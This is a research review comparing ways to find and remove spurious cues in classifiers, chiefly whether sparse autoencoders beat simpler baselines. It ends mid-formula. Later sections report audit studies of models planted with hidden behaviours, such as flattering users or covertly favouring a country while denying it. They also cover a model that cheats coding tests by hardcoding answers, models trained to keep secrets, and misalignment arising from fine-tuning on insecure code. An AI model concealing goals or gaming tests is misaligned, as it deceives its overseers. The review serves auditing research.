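Linear concept erasure edits activation vectors so that no linear classifier can predict from them whether an example has the cue. The basic step is a projection, which subtracts each vector's component along a direction c that tracks the cue, here gender. Removing a first probe's direction before training a second uses the same operation.

Suppose vectors have only two entries and c = (1, 0). Removing the cue changes a biography's vector from (3, 2) to (0, 2), and a classifier that predicts profession from the second entry still makes the same prediction.

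The projection does more damage if the profession direction overlaps with c. Suppose the average nurse and the average professor are 5 units apart along (0.6, 0.8), so they differ by (3, 4). After the projection they differ by (0, 4), so the distance between them falls from 5 to 4. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is s, the projection leaves √(1 − s²) of the distance, which is 80 per cent for s = 0.6 but only 31 per cent for s = 0.95.

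One projection often leaves traces of gender along other directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the step in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier to predict gender, project out the direction it uses, train another classifier on the result, and continue until no new classifier does better than guessing. For the biographies, they used 300 classifiers on vectors from BERT.

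Later work showed that a single well-chosen step is enough. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. Erasing gender therefore requires removing only the difference d between the average vectors for women and men. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one projection along d hides gender about as well as 35 rounds of projection.

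LEACE is the single-step edit that changes the vectors least. For a yes-or-no cue, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Suppose a vector has two entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and only the first differs on average between men and women. An ordinary projection sets the first entry to zero. LEACE sets it to 0.6 times the second entry, which is the best linear estimate of the first entry from the second. The average squared change is 0.64 with LEACE and 1 with the ordinary projection.

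The developers of both methods measured bias on the biographies by the gap in true positive rates. For each occupation, this is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, minus the same share for men. They took the root mean square of the 28 gaps, so a score of 0 would mean no gap in any occupation.

| Method, on BERT vectors | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
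|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3 | 77.3 | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3 | 78.1 | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Refitting the occupation classifier after LEACE brought back much of the gap, probably because LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over the whole dataset but not within each occupation. If female nurses score 1 above male nurses along some direction, and female professors score 1 below male professors, the overall averages can still be equal, and a refitted classifier can use that direction. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this problem by training each gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also distinguishes erasing a cue globally from erasing it within each class of the task.

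Erasure also can't remove every trace of gender from an accurate occupation classifier. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that someone who knew only each person's occupation could guess their gender correctly 62 per cent of the time. Linear erasure doesn't prevent nonlinear classifiers from detecting gender either. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting it fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network still reached 85 per cent.

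The more serious limit is that gender and profession labels are identical in the ambiguous biographies. Suppose female nurses are at (3, 2) and male professors at (−3, −2). The difference between women and men is (6, 4), and so is the difference between nurses and professors. Projecting it out moves every training example to (0, 0), so the classifier has nothing to learn from. Some newer methods, such as SPLINCE, erase a cue while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label, but here those two requirements contradict each other.

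A researcher could avoid this by learning the gender direction from other texts, where men and women have all sorts of jobs. Using a list of word pairs such as "she" and "he" would take even less work, but it misses much of the gender information. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word vectors, gender could still be predicted with 80.7 per cent accuracy after removing ten directions derived from such pairs, compared with 54.4 per cent after removing ten learned directions. Nobody seems to have fitted an eraser on outside text and then applied it to the ambiguous biographies, although this would be a natural method to compare with SHIFT.

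### Retraining the last layer on a balanced set

A small set of examples that break the link between cue and label is often enough to fix a classifier. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network on all the data in the usual way, then replace its last layer with a logistic regression fitted to a small set with equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and cue. They need cue labels only to assemble this balanced set. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), is one of those Ahsan and colleagues compared with ablation on images.

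The table compares worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on four standard datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender; only 1 per cent of the photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the cue is negation. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the cue is a mention of a group such as Muslims. Group DRO is an established method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss.

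| Method | Cue labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Last-layer retraining matches Group DRO on three of the four datasets with far fewer cue labels. It works because the network has usually learned the intended property but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the expected background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent on normal test images and 94 per cent on test images with plain grey backgrounds.

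That network had already trained on ImageNet, which probably helped it recognise birds on any background. In another test, the team trained a network without such pretraining on images of a handwritten digit above a car or truck, where the digit always matched the label. They could not reliably recover the vehicle type from its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can also lose useful information before its last layer. They retrain on features selected from all layers, which improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

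In the biographies test, the oracle of Marks and colleagues is in effect a last layer trained on balanced data, so its 93.0 per cent accuracy on Pythia is what last-layer retraining achieves with plenty of balanced examples. It is unknown how far accuracy falls with only a few dozen.

### Upweighting the first classifier's mistakes

If the training data contain some examples that break the pattern but nobody has marked them, a classifier's own mistakes can help find them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train a first classifier for a limited number of steps and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set E. They then train a second classifier with a higher weight λ on those examples:

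J = λ Σ_{j∈E} ℓⱼ + Σ_{j∉E} ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on example j. The first classifier's training has to stop early, because if it memorised the training data, there would be no misclassified examples to collect.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 biographies are typical (male professors and female nurses) and 50 are atypical. The first classifier relies on gender and misclassifies 40 atypical biographies and 10 typical ones. With λ = 20, the total weight of the atypical biographies is 40 × 20 + 10 = 810, and that of the typical ones is 10 × 20 + 940 = 1,140. Gender now matches profession in 58 per cent of the weighted data instead of 95 per cent, so it is a much less useful shortcut.

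On the four datasets in the table, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 percentage points on average and closed 75 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. But Liu and colleagues found that it still needed cue labels on a validation set to choose λ and the stopping point. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone with such labels should use them to train the classifier, not just to tune it. Their results support this, since last-layer retraining did better than Just Train Twice on all four datasets.

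Just Train Twice fails on the ambiguous biographies, as any reweighting method would, because they include no female professors or male nurses to upweight. The first classifier's few mistakes would be on unusual male professors and female nurses, and gender predicts the label perfectly for them too. Some might also be mislabelled, and upweighting those would make the classifier worse.

### Deleting or swapping gendered words

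Someone who knows that gender is the problem can delete gendered words from the text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from biographies, overall accuracy stayed about the same, but a classifier could still predict gender from the remaining text with up to 68.2 per cent accuracy, even with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The most informative remaining words included "husband", "mother" and "women". These could be deleted too, but so many words correlate slightly with gender that deleting all of them would destroy the biographies.

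A cue has to be deleted from the test data as well as the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network without gendered words. When "she" appeared in a test biography, this network paid more attention to it than a network trained with gendered words did. The researchers attribute this to the network's word vectors, which relate "she" to words it had seen in training.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared deletion with balancing. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the original biographies, on biographies without gendered words, and on a subset with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They then measured the correlation between each occupation's gap in true positive rates between men and women and its share of women. They also scored how easily a probe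 could extract gender from the model, with higher scores meaning easier extraction.

| Training data | Correlation | Correlation after retraining the last layer | Ease of extracting gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 4.12 |
| Gendered words deleted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
| Balanced subset | 0.32 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

Balancing reduced the bias in the predictions far more than deletion did, but most of the effect disappeared when the team retrained the last layer. Gender was still easy to extract from the balanced model, so a new last layer could use it again. Deletion removed more of the gender information, but the remaining words were enough to produce most of the bias.

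Deletion may work better when there are only two professions. In the repeat of the SHIFT experiment described earlier, deletion at the best layer did about as well as SHIFT with retraining.

Swapping gendered words instead would create the missing examples. Changing "she" to "he" in a nurse's biography, for instance, produces a correctly labeled biography of a male nurse. Orgad and colleagues tried this on a different task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, and it cut the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 to 2.30 points. There seems to be no published test of word swapping on the ambiguous biographies. Such a test would take little work, though the swaps would leave subtler signs of gender tied to profession.

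First names can also substitute for gender labels. *What's in a Name?* (2019) penalizes a classifier for treating people differently based on the word vectors of their names. On the full biographies, this reduced the gap in true positive rates only from 0.173 to 0.165.

### Asking a language model for the profession

A language model can name the profession in a biography without any training on the biased data. The prompt specifies the task, so there is no ambiguity about whether to predict gender or profession. The model may still have learned stereotypes from its general training text.

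Several teams have tried this on the biographies with all 28 occupations. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.1 chose the right occupation for 72.4 per cent of biographies overall, 76.4 per cent of women's and 69.2 per cent of men's. The best alternative debiasing method in that comparison raised overall accuracy to 77.1 per cent but left the gap between men and women about the same. These results come from a reduced version of the dataset, so they are only roughly comparable with the 79 to 81 per cent that trained classifiers reached on BERT vectors.

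Very small models do much worse. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 30,000 biographies. SmolLM2-360M was right 13.9 per cent of the time and SmolLM2-1.7B 28.7 per cent, though always answering "professor" would have scored 30 per cent. The paper measures bias by how much the predicted occupations differ between men and women. Even a perfect classifier would show a gap, because the men and women in the data have different jobs, so a low figure isn't necessarily good.

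*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested a model on 135 biographies of women and 135 of men for each occupation. The model identified an occupation more reliably when the person's first name matched the occupation's gender stereotype.

No model in these tests chose only between nurse and professor, so none of the results can be compared directly with SHIFT's. The two-way choice is much easier, and leading models are now far stronger than the ones tested, so one of them would probably come close to the oracle. If running it on every biography cost too much, a researcher could have it label a few hundred new biographies of men and women and use those to retrain the small classifier's last layer.

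### Finding a spurious factor in fine-tuning gradients

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, from May 2026, presents GRASP, a method that aims to remove a spurious cue without cue labels, balanced examples or a person's description of the cue. GRASP applies to language models that learn a new task through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small update ΔW to each of many weight matrices.

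The method fine-tunes the model twice. After the first run, it finds the strongest single pattern in each update, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u (the top singular vectors of ΔW). It then discards the updates and fine-tunes again from the start, removing that pattern from the gradient g at every step:

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The angle brackets measure how much of the pattern is in g. The second run therefore can't strengthen the pattern, but it leaves in place anything the original model already represented along those directions, which ablation would remove.

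The method rests on three assumptions. The spurious factor must push the weights in the same direction in every example, and the task must be varied enough that its own effect spreads over many directions. The link between factor and task must also surprise the original model, so that it produces larger gradients than the task does. Under these assumptions, with many training examples, the match between the pattern found and the true spurious factor is at least

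1 − 2m / (a√r)

where m is the strength of the task's average push, a is the strength of the factor's push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. A perfect match is 1. If the factor is five times as strong as the task and r = 16, the match is at least 0.9. If they are equally strong and r = 1, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing.

The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Fine-tuning such a model on insecure code can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. One comparison method, CAFT, ablates directions during fine-tuning and has a version that uses SAE latents, so the experiment is also a rare direct comparison with SAEs. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, and performance at writing insecure code.

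| Method | Labels for the unwanted factor | Misaligned answers (%) | Task performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with SAE latents | Yes | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| CAFT with principal components | Yes | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| GRASP, 3 passes through the data | No | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP did better than both versions of CAFT on both measures. A true misalignment rate of up to about 0.4 per cent could still produce no misaligned answers in a sample of at most 800, but GRASP's advantage over SAE latents is clear. In a second experiment, on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent with no loss of performance on the task. In a third, fine-tuning on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other subjects by 13.7 percentage points, and GRASP cut that rise to 6.1 points.

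The researchers chose these datasets because the assumptions seemed likely to hold. The biographies don't fit the assumptions well, because the model would already associate nurses with women and choosing between two professions isn't a varied task. The original SHIFT classifier is also a logistic regression, so its weight update is a single direction containing both gender and profession, and GRASP would block that whole direction.

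A person may still have to judge whether the pattern is worth removing. The paper suggests that users inspect it, because the strongest pattern in an update could be part of the task.

### Sparse decision layers

Researchers could also read a classifier's cues before SAEs existed. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced a network's last layer with one that uses far fewer neurons. They fitted it with the elastic net, a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero:

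minimise over β: prediction error + λ [ (1 − α) ½ Σᵢ βᵢ² + α Σᵢ |βᵢ| ]

Wong and colleagues applied a sparsity penalty to ordinary neurons, so their work shows what the penalty can achieve without a sparse autoencoder. CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, applies a similar penalty to latents.

With a sparse layer, an ImageNet classifier used only 20 to 30 of its 2,048 neurons for each class, and its accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 per cent. To test whether this made the classifier easier to understand, researchers showed people images representing five of the neurons for a class, without naming the class, and asked which of three photographs the classifier would match most strongly to that class. People were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the original one, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

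The method also exposed cues in text classifiers. One toxic-comment classifier was known to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had trained a second version to correct this. Wong and colleagues made word clouds for the neurons in each sparse layer. In the corrected model, identity words made up 43 per cent of the clouds for "not toxic", so the model now treated them as signs that a comment was not toxic. Adding the word "christianity" to some toxic comments changed its prediction.

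This used no cue labels, and a researcher could remove such a cue by dropping the neurons and refitting the layer, much as in SHIFT. Marks and colleagues gave up on interpreting neurons in Pythia-70M, but they searched throughout a general language model, whereas Wong and colleagues looked only at the last layer of models already trained for the task, where neurons may be easier to interpret. Testing this on the ambiguous biographies would require fine-tuning a model on them first, which might mix gender and profession in the same neurons.

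### What 67 judgements are worth

Nobody seems to have measured how many cue labels or balanced examples would match one person's review of the 67 latents in SHIFT. The closest evidence comes from Ahsan and colleagues' work on images. On one tumour classifier, last-layer retraining failed badly with 25 labelled images per group, but with 200 it nearly matched ablating latents. Their method used those same labels to select the latents, though, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of a person's review.

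A simple experiment would be to retrain the last layer of the Pythia classifier on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 biographies per group, and see at what size worst-group accuracy passes the 89.0 per cent that SHIFT reached with retraining. The experiment would also need to time people labelling the biographies and judging SHIFT's features.

Whether reading latents takes less work than searching for atypical examples would depend mostly on how rare those examples are. At one minute per latent, the review takes a little over an hour. In that time, a person who needs ten seconds per biography could check about 400. If one nurse in ten is a man, 400 nurses' biographies would include about 40 men, which might well be enough to retrain a last layer. If only one in a thousand is a man, the search would probably find none, while reading the latents would take the same time as before. A program can find male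 nurses by their pronouns, so for gender the search would take even less time than this estimate suggests. Reading latents is more likely to save work when the cue is hard to search for and atypical examples are very rare.

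## Whether sparse autoencoders add a capability or only save effort

An SAE might let an analyst find cues that would never turn up with other tools, or it might only turn up the same cues sooner. Let R(t) be the share of a dataset's hidden cues that an analyst finds with a given tool in t hours. The SAE saves effort if its curve rises faster but another tool's curve eventually reaches the same height, and it adds a capability if its curve levels off higher than the others. In practice the difference can blur, because analysts will usually miss a cue that takes a month to find by other means.

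Nobody seems to have measured these curves for spurious cues, so both sides of the dispute rely on indirect evidence.

### Advantages that disappeared

Much of the evidence that ordinary methods match SAEs comes from researchers who hoped for the opposite. Subhash and Josh, who led the 113-dataset study, say that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the two of them worked hard on a better baseline, and then the advantage vanished. This happened with early results on label noise, combining tokens and small training sets. In their first blog post, they reported that SAE probes beat the best of five ordinary classifiers in 27 per cent of tests, and in 35 per cent of tests with fewer than 34 training examples. In the full study, SAE probes gave a practitioner no meaningful gain at any training size.

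The two studies used different SAEs, but both results could hold for the same SAE. A method that does better on a third of datasets helps only if the user can tell in advance which datasets those are. Suppose an SAE probe gains 0.03 of AUC on 35 datasets out of 100 and loses 0.03 on the other 65. Choosing the better method for each dataset would gain about 0.01 on average, while always using the SAE probe would lose about 0.01. With so few examples, validation data are a poor guide to which method to choose.

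Newer SAE designs have not clearly improved probing so far. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes on the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

These results all measure prediction, but an SAE that predicts worse than logistic regression can still be easier to learn from. Subhash and Josh think the best current case for SAEs is for tasks such as finding faults in datasets. They reached similar findings with ordinary methods, but say it was considerably easier with latents because tools such as Neuronpedia already existed, so the advantage they claim here is saved effort. They also defend SAEs on the grounds that an ordinary probe may miss a cue that ranks second or third. Finding such cues would be an added capability, but nobody has yet tested this on a dataset with several known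 cues.

### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed that if SAEs will eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team therefore looked for a task that matters outside interpretability research and where they could compare SAEs with well-built baselines.

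They chose to detect harmful intent in chatbot prompts. Their training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a chatbot's refusals, to some prompts. They tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

Probes that used only a few latents coped worse with new prompts than an ordinary linear probe did. The team had expected the reverse, because they thought such probes would pick up the main concepts and ignore incidental cues. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about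 half the gap.

Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. When the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones.

Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and suspected that their field had invested too much in it. They still kept SAEs as a tool and were especially hopeful about using them to explore unexplained failures.

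The project included a small example of that use. One of the latents that best separated the two training datasets seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked and found that Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They also used latents to find differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these before the final comparison.

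The linear probe therefore did better on data that the SAE had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the value of SAEs, since the linear probe would presumably have learned the same cues. They don't report training the probe on the uncleaned data as well, which could have measured the effect. They also think they could plausibly have found the cues without an SAE, given more time. By their account, latents saved them effort, and it is unclear whether latents did anything more.

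### Finding a fault first and checking the baseline afterwards

In the full-stop, CoLA and question-mark cases, researchers found the fault through a latent. In the first two, they then checked whether an ordinary probe could have revealed it, by which time they knew the answer. This matters because an analyst finds a fault only if the tool displays evidence of it and the analyst recognises that evidence:

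P(found) = P(displayed) × P(recognised | displayed)

A check after the fact tests only whether the tool displays the evidence, not whether a newcomer would notice it. The ordinary probe did contain the information, since its top tokens included a lot of punctuation. People who already suspect full stops will see them in that list, but a newcomer might dismiss them as noise. Even if only four in ten newcomers would recognise the pattern, discovery would look certain in hindsight.

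The problem is less serious for CoLA. Analysts routinely look for wrong labels by reading the examples on which a classifier most confidently contradicts the label, and the sentences at the top of logistic regression's list were such obviously bad English that few analysts would have missed them. Analysts much less often run a probe over millions of unrelated tokens to see what it responds to, so the full-stop case depends more on hindsight.

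Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes, unless they had read the prompts. But reading the prompts is a serious alternative. If three in ten Alpaca prompts were questions, someone who read 20 from each dataset would see about six questions in the Alpaca sample and none in the other.

The order of discovery also biases the comparison in favour of SAEs. Researchers checked the baseline only on faults that a latent had already revealed, so the SAE had a perfect record on those faults and the baseline could at best match it. Suppose ten datasets have one cue each, and latents and probes each reveal six cues, four of them the same. A researcher who starts from the latents' discoveries will find that probes match four out of six and conclude that latents are better. Starting from the probes' discoveries would lead to the opposite conclusion.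 Neither comparison would include the two cues that both tools missed.

Hindsight therefore helps the baseline while the choice of cases helps the SAE, and three anecdotes can't show which bias is larger.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues think both sides are right, but about different tasks. In their view, SAEs are strong at discovering concepts nobody has named yet but weak at acting on named ones. Besides the 113-dataset study, they cite a benchmark of 500 named concepts where four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, detected them better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than an SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept.

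Later evidence on named concepts is similar. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of how well methods could make a chatbot answer in a chosen language. A method that used raw activations scored 84.5, and a similar one that used SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

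For discovery, Peng and colleagues point to a method that uses latents to generate hypotheses about why some news headlines get more clicks or how speeches in Congress differ by party. It produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, word sequences or prompting did, and human raters found them more helpful.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain every result. Finding the full stops was a discovery task, and an ordinary probe revealed them too. Some studies also use stronger baselines than others, so some of the positive results on discovery might shrink if researchers put as much effort into the alternatives as Subhash and Josh did.

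*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares an SAE method with a language model that reads pairs of responses. In one experiment, both methods found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. Only the language model method detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In another experiment, both methods found that a new version of Google's Gemini used more tables. The language model described this as presenting structured information, while the SAE method described it as using more "|" and "-" characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported an increase in mathematical notation.

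The paper recommends language models for broader differences and SAEs for details such as tokens and formatting. Many spurious cues are small details of this kind. A language model that summarises how harmful and harmless prompts differ would probably describe the harm first and might never mention brackets. But text length is also a common cue, and the SAE method missed it here.

Peng and colleagues recognise that some people will accept their distinction and still care more about acting on known concepts. But when debugging a dataset, finding a cue is often harder than dealing with it, since an analyst who knows about a cue can usually count it and balance the data with ordinary tools.

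### What an SAE costs

Training an SAE from scratch for one dataset would rarely make sense. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) states that each SAE requires more than a billion training examples. Checking for full stops with the ordinary probe took about 2.8 million tokens, less than 1/350 as many.

A smaller training budget may be enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained with a budget of 5 million scored 0.099 on removing spurious cues, compared with 0.100 for one with a budget of 300 million. But each SAE closed only about a tenth of the gap to the oracle, so the test was unlikely to reveal any advantage of the larger budget. Both SAEs also had nearly 2,000 latents active at once, far too many for a person to read.

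Most analysts can avoid training an SAE by using a public one. As Smith and colleagues point out, it doesn't have to belong to the model the analyst wants to train, because the aim is to learn about the data. Someone building a classifier on a large model without SAEs could inspect the training texts with a smaller model that has them.

Reuse also saves work in interpreting latents. A latent stays the same across datasets, so one person's description can serve everybody, while each new probe needs a fresh interpretation. But a probe takes little extra computation. An analyst can run 2.8 million tokens through a model once and save the activation vectors, which take up about 20 gigabytes at about 3,500 entries per vector and two bytes per entry. Scoring all those tokens with a new probe then takes one multiplication per entry. Somebody could build a website that makes this as convenient as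 Neuronpedia makes viewing latents, so SAEs seemed easier partly because people had already built the tools for them.

Shared descriptions are a more lasting advantage, but they are sometimes wrong, as with the latents for Italy and for full stops. Writing new descriptions from the dataset at hand is safer and need not take much effort. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) first tests which latents have a statistically significant effect, then describes only those. Such a search needs a strict threshold, because with 65,536 latents and a 5 per cent significance level, more than 3,000 would pass by chance even if none had a real effect.

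An SAE can be cheaper to run than a language model, but the savings reported in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* don't include the analyst's time. Reading the top 20 latents for all 113 datasets would take about 38 hours at one minute per latent, while reading one list of top tokens per dataset would take under four hours at two minutes per list. The latents would have to reveal much more than the token lists to justify the extra time.

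The SAE can't represent some cues, such as the French phrases that the "living room" latent missed, and this drawback is the easiest to overlook. Subhash and Josh found that a "control group" latent had the same problem in Spanish, German and French, and they blame the SAE's mostly English training data.

Chance also affects which cues an SAE can reveal, because training from a different random start gives partly different latents. A cue that the analyst has confirmed by counting is still valid, but another SAE might have revealed a different one. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that makes dictionaries 17.6 per cent more consistent than the average of six SAE designs. The method replaces the SAE's single calculation with a separate optimisation for every input, which takes more computation.

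### Blinded studies and planted flaws

The study closest to a blinded test of cue discovery used images and no SAEs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on a cue the researchers planted. The researchers warned only one of the two groups of participants about possible cues.

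Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction, TCAV measures how much the prediction depends on concepts a user has named, and influence functions list the training images that most affected it. The table gives the median rating on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

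| Explanation | No warning, sound classifier | No warning, faulty classifier | Warning, sound classifier | Warning, faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people without a warning to reject the faulty classifier, and that only TCAV led people with a warning to reject it. The medians can also be read more mildly, because people using SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty classifier a point below the sound one with or without a warning. The warning lowered TCAV users' ratings of both classifiers equally, so it seems to have made them more suspicious in general. Still, a neutral rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

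*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. It also proposes a way to compare methods in that situation.

SAEs might do better in such a study because they supply a list of candidate concepts, whereas TCAV needs the user to name the concept first. The best evidence on this comes from audits in which an AI agent looks for a flaw that researchers have planted in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation.

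The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, in which a second language model wrote many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

The SAE's most striking success was with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent's score rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 with latents, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model while refining their tools, so all of these scores are a less reliable guide to new cases. In another case, the model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The SAE displayed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't recognise it as evidence of the cheating and asked only generic coding questions.

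By Peng and colleagues' definition this is a discovery task, so the result counts against their claim. But the agent only saw latents that were active on 50 generic prompts, and had no labels to rank them by. Someone with a labelled dataset can sort latents by how differently they respond to the two classes, which is a large part of why the method is practical. The audits therefore provide better evidence about finding flaws in models than about finding flaws in labelled data.

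In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit from latents. They trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and asked another language model to guess it. SAEs consistently raised the success rate, but simpler tricks, such as starting the model's answer with "My secret is:", worked better.

For the gender secret, the guesser was told that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between male and female. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* used a model with the same secret but gave no such hint, and neither its SAE method nor its language model found the assumption about gender. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the first applied the SAE to the secretive model's own activations, while the second gave its methods only the model's answers,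 which rarely revealed the assumption. Even so, choosing between two genders is much easier than identifying gender as the secret.

### A fair test

Subhash and Josh suggest that a benchmark that requires a lot of interpretability work in little time might favour SAEs. An independent team could build one by preparing 40 labelled text datasets and planting up to three cues in each. The cues should vary in strength and in kind, from final punctuation to an academic tone. Some datasets should be in languages other than English, and ten should contain no planted cue. The team would keep the list of cues secret until the end.

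Analysts would then search the datasets with five tools:

- an SAE with descriptions and example texts
- an ordinary probe with its top tokens and most confident predictions
- a language model that reads samples and suggests patterns
- word counts with a table of text lengths and final characters
- the texts alone

Each tool would need an equally polished interface, or the test would mostly measure software quality. Every analyst should use all five tools but never see the same dataset twice, because nobody can repeat a blind search after learning the answer. They might have 30 minutes per dataset, including the tool's running time.

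Recording when each analyst reports each cue would give the curves R(t) directly. A smaller group could continue for several hours to see whether those with slower tools catch up. Giving some analysts all the tools and others all but the SAE would also help show what an SAE adds for a team that already has the other tools.

The scoring should penalise false alarms, because a tool can make an investigation worse. In AuditBench, a method meant to make the models more honest lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models generated false confessions. But some reports of unplanned cues will be correct, since real datasets have cues of their own. Judges who don't know which tool an analyst used could check these reports by counting.

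Existing tests of discovery do not measure this kind of success. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), for example, compares the concepts a method finds in summaries of bills and in Wikipedia paragraphs with concepts people wrote down for the same texts. A person listing the main ideas in a bill would have no reason to mention that the text ends in a space.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of searches that each tool needs, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level:

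n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

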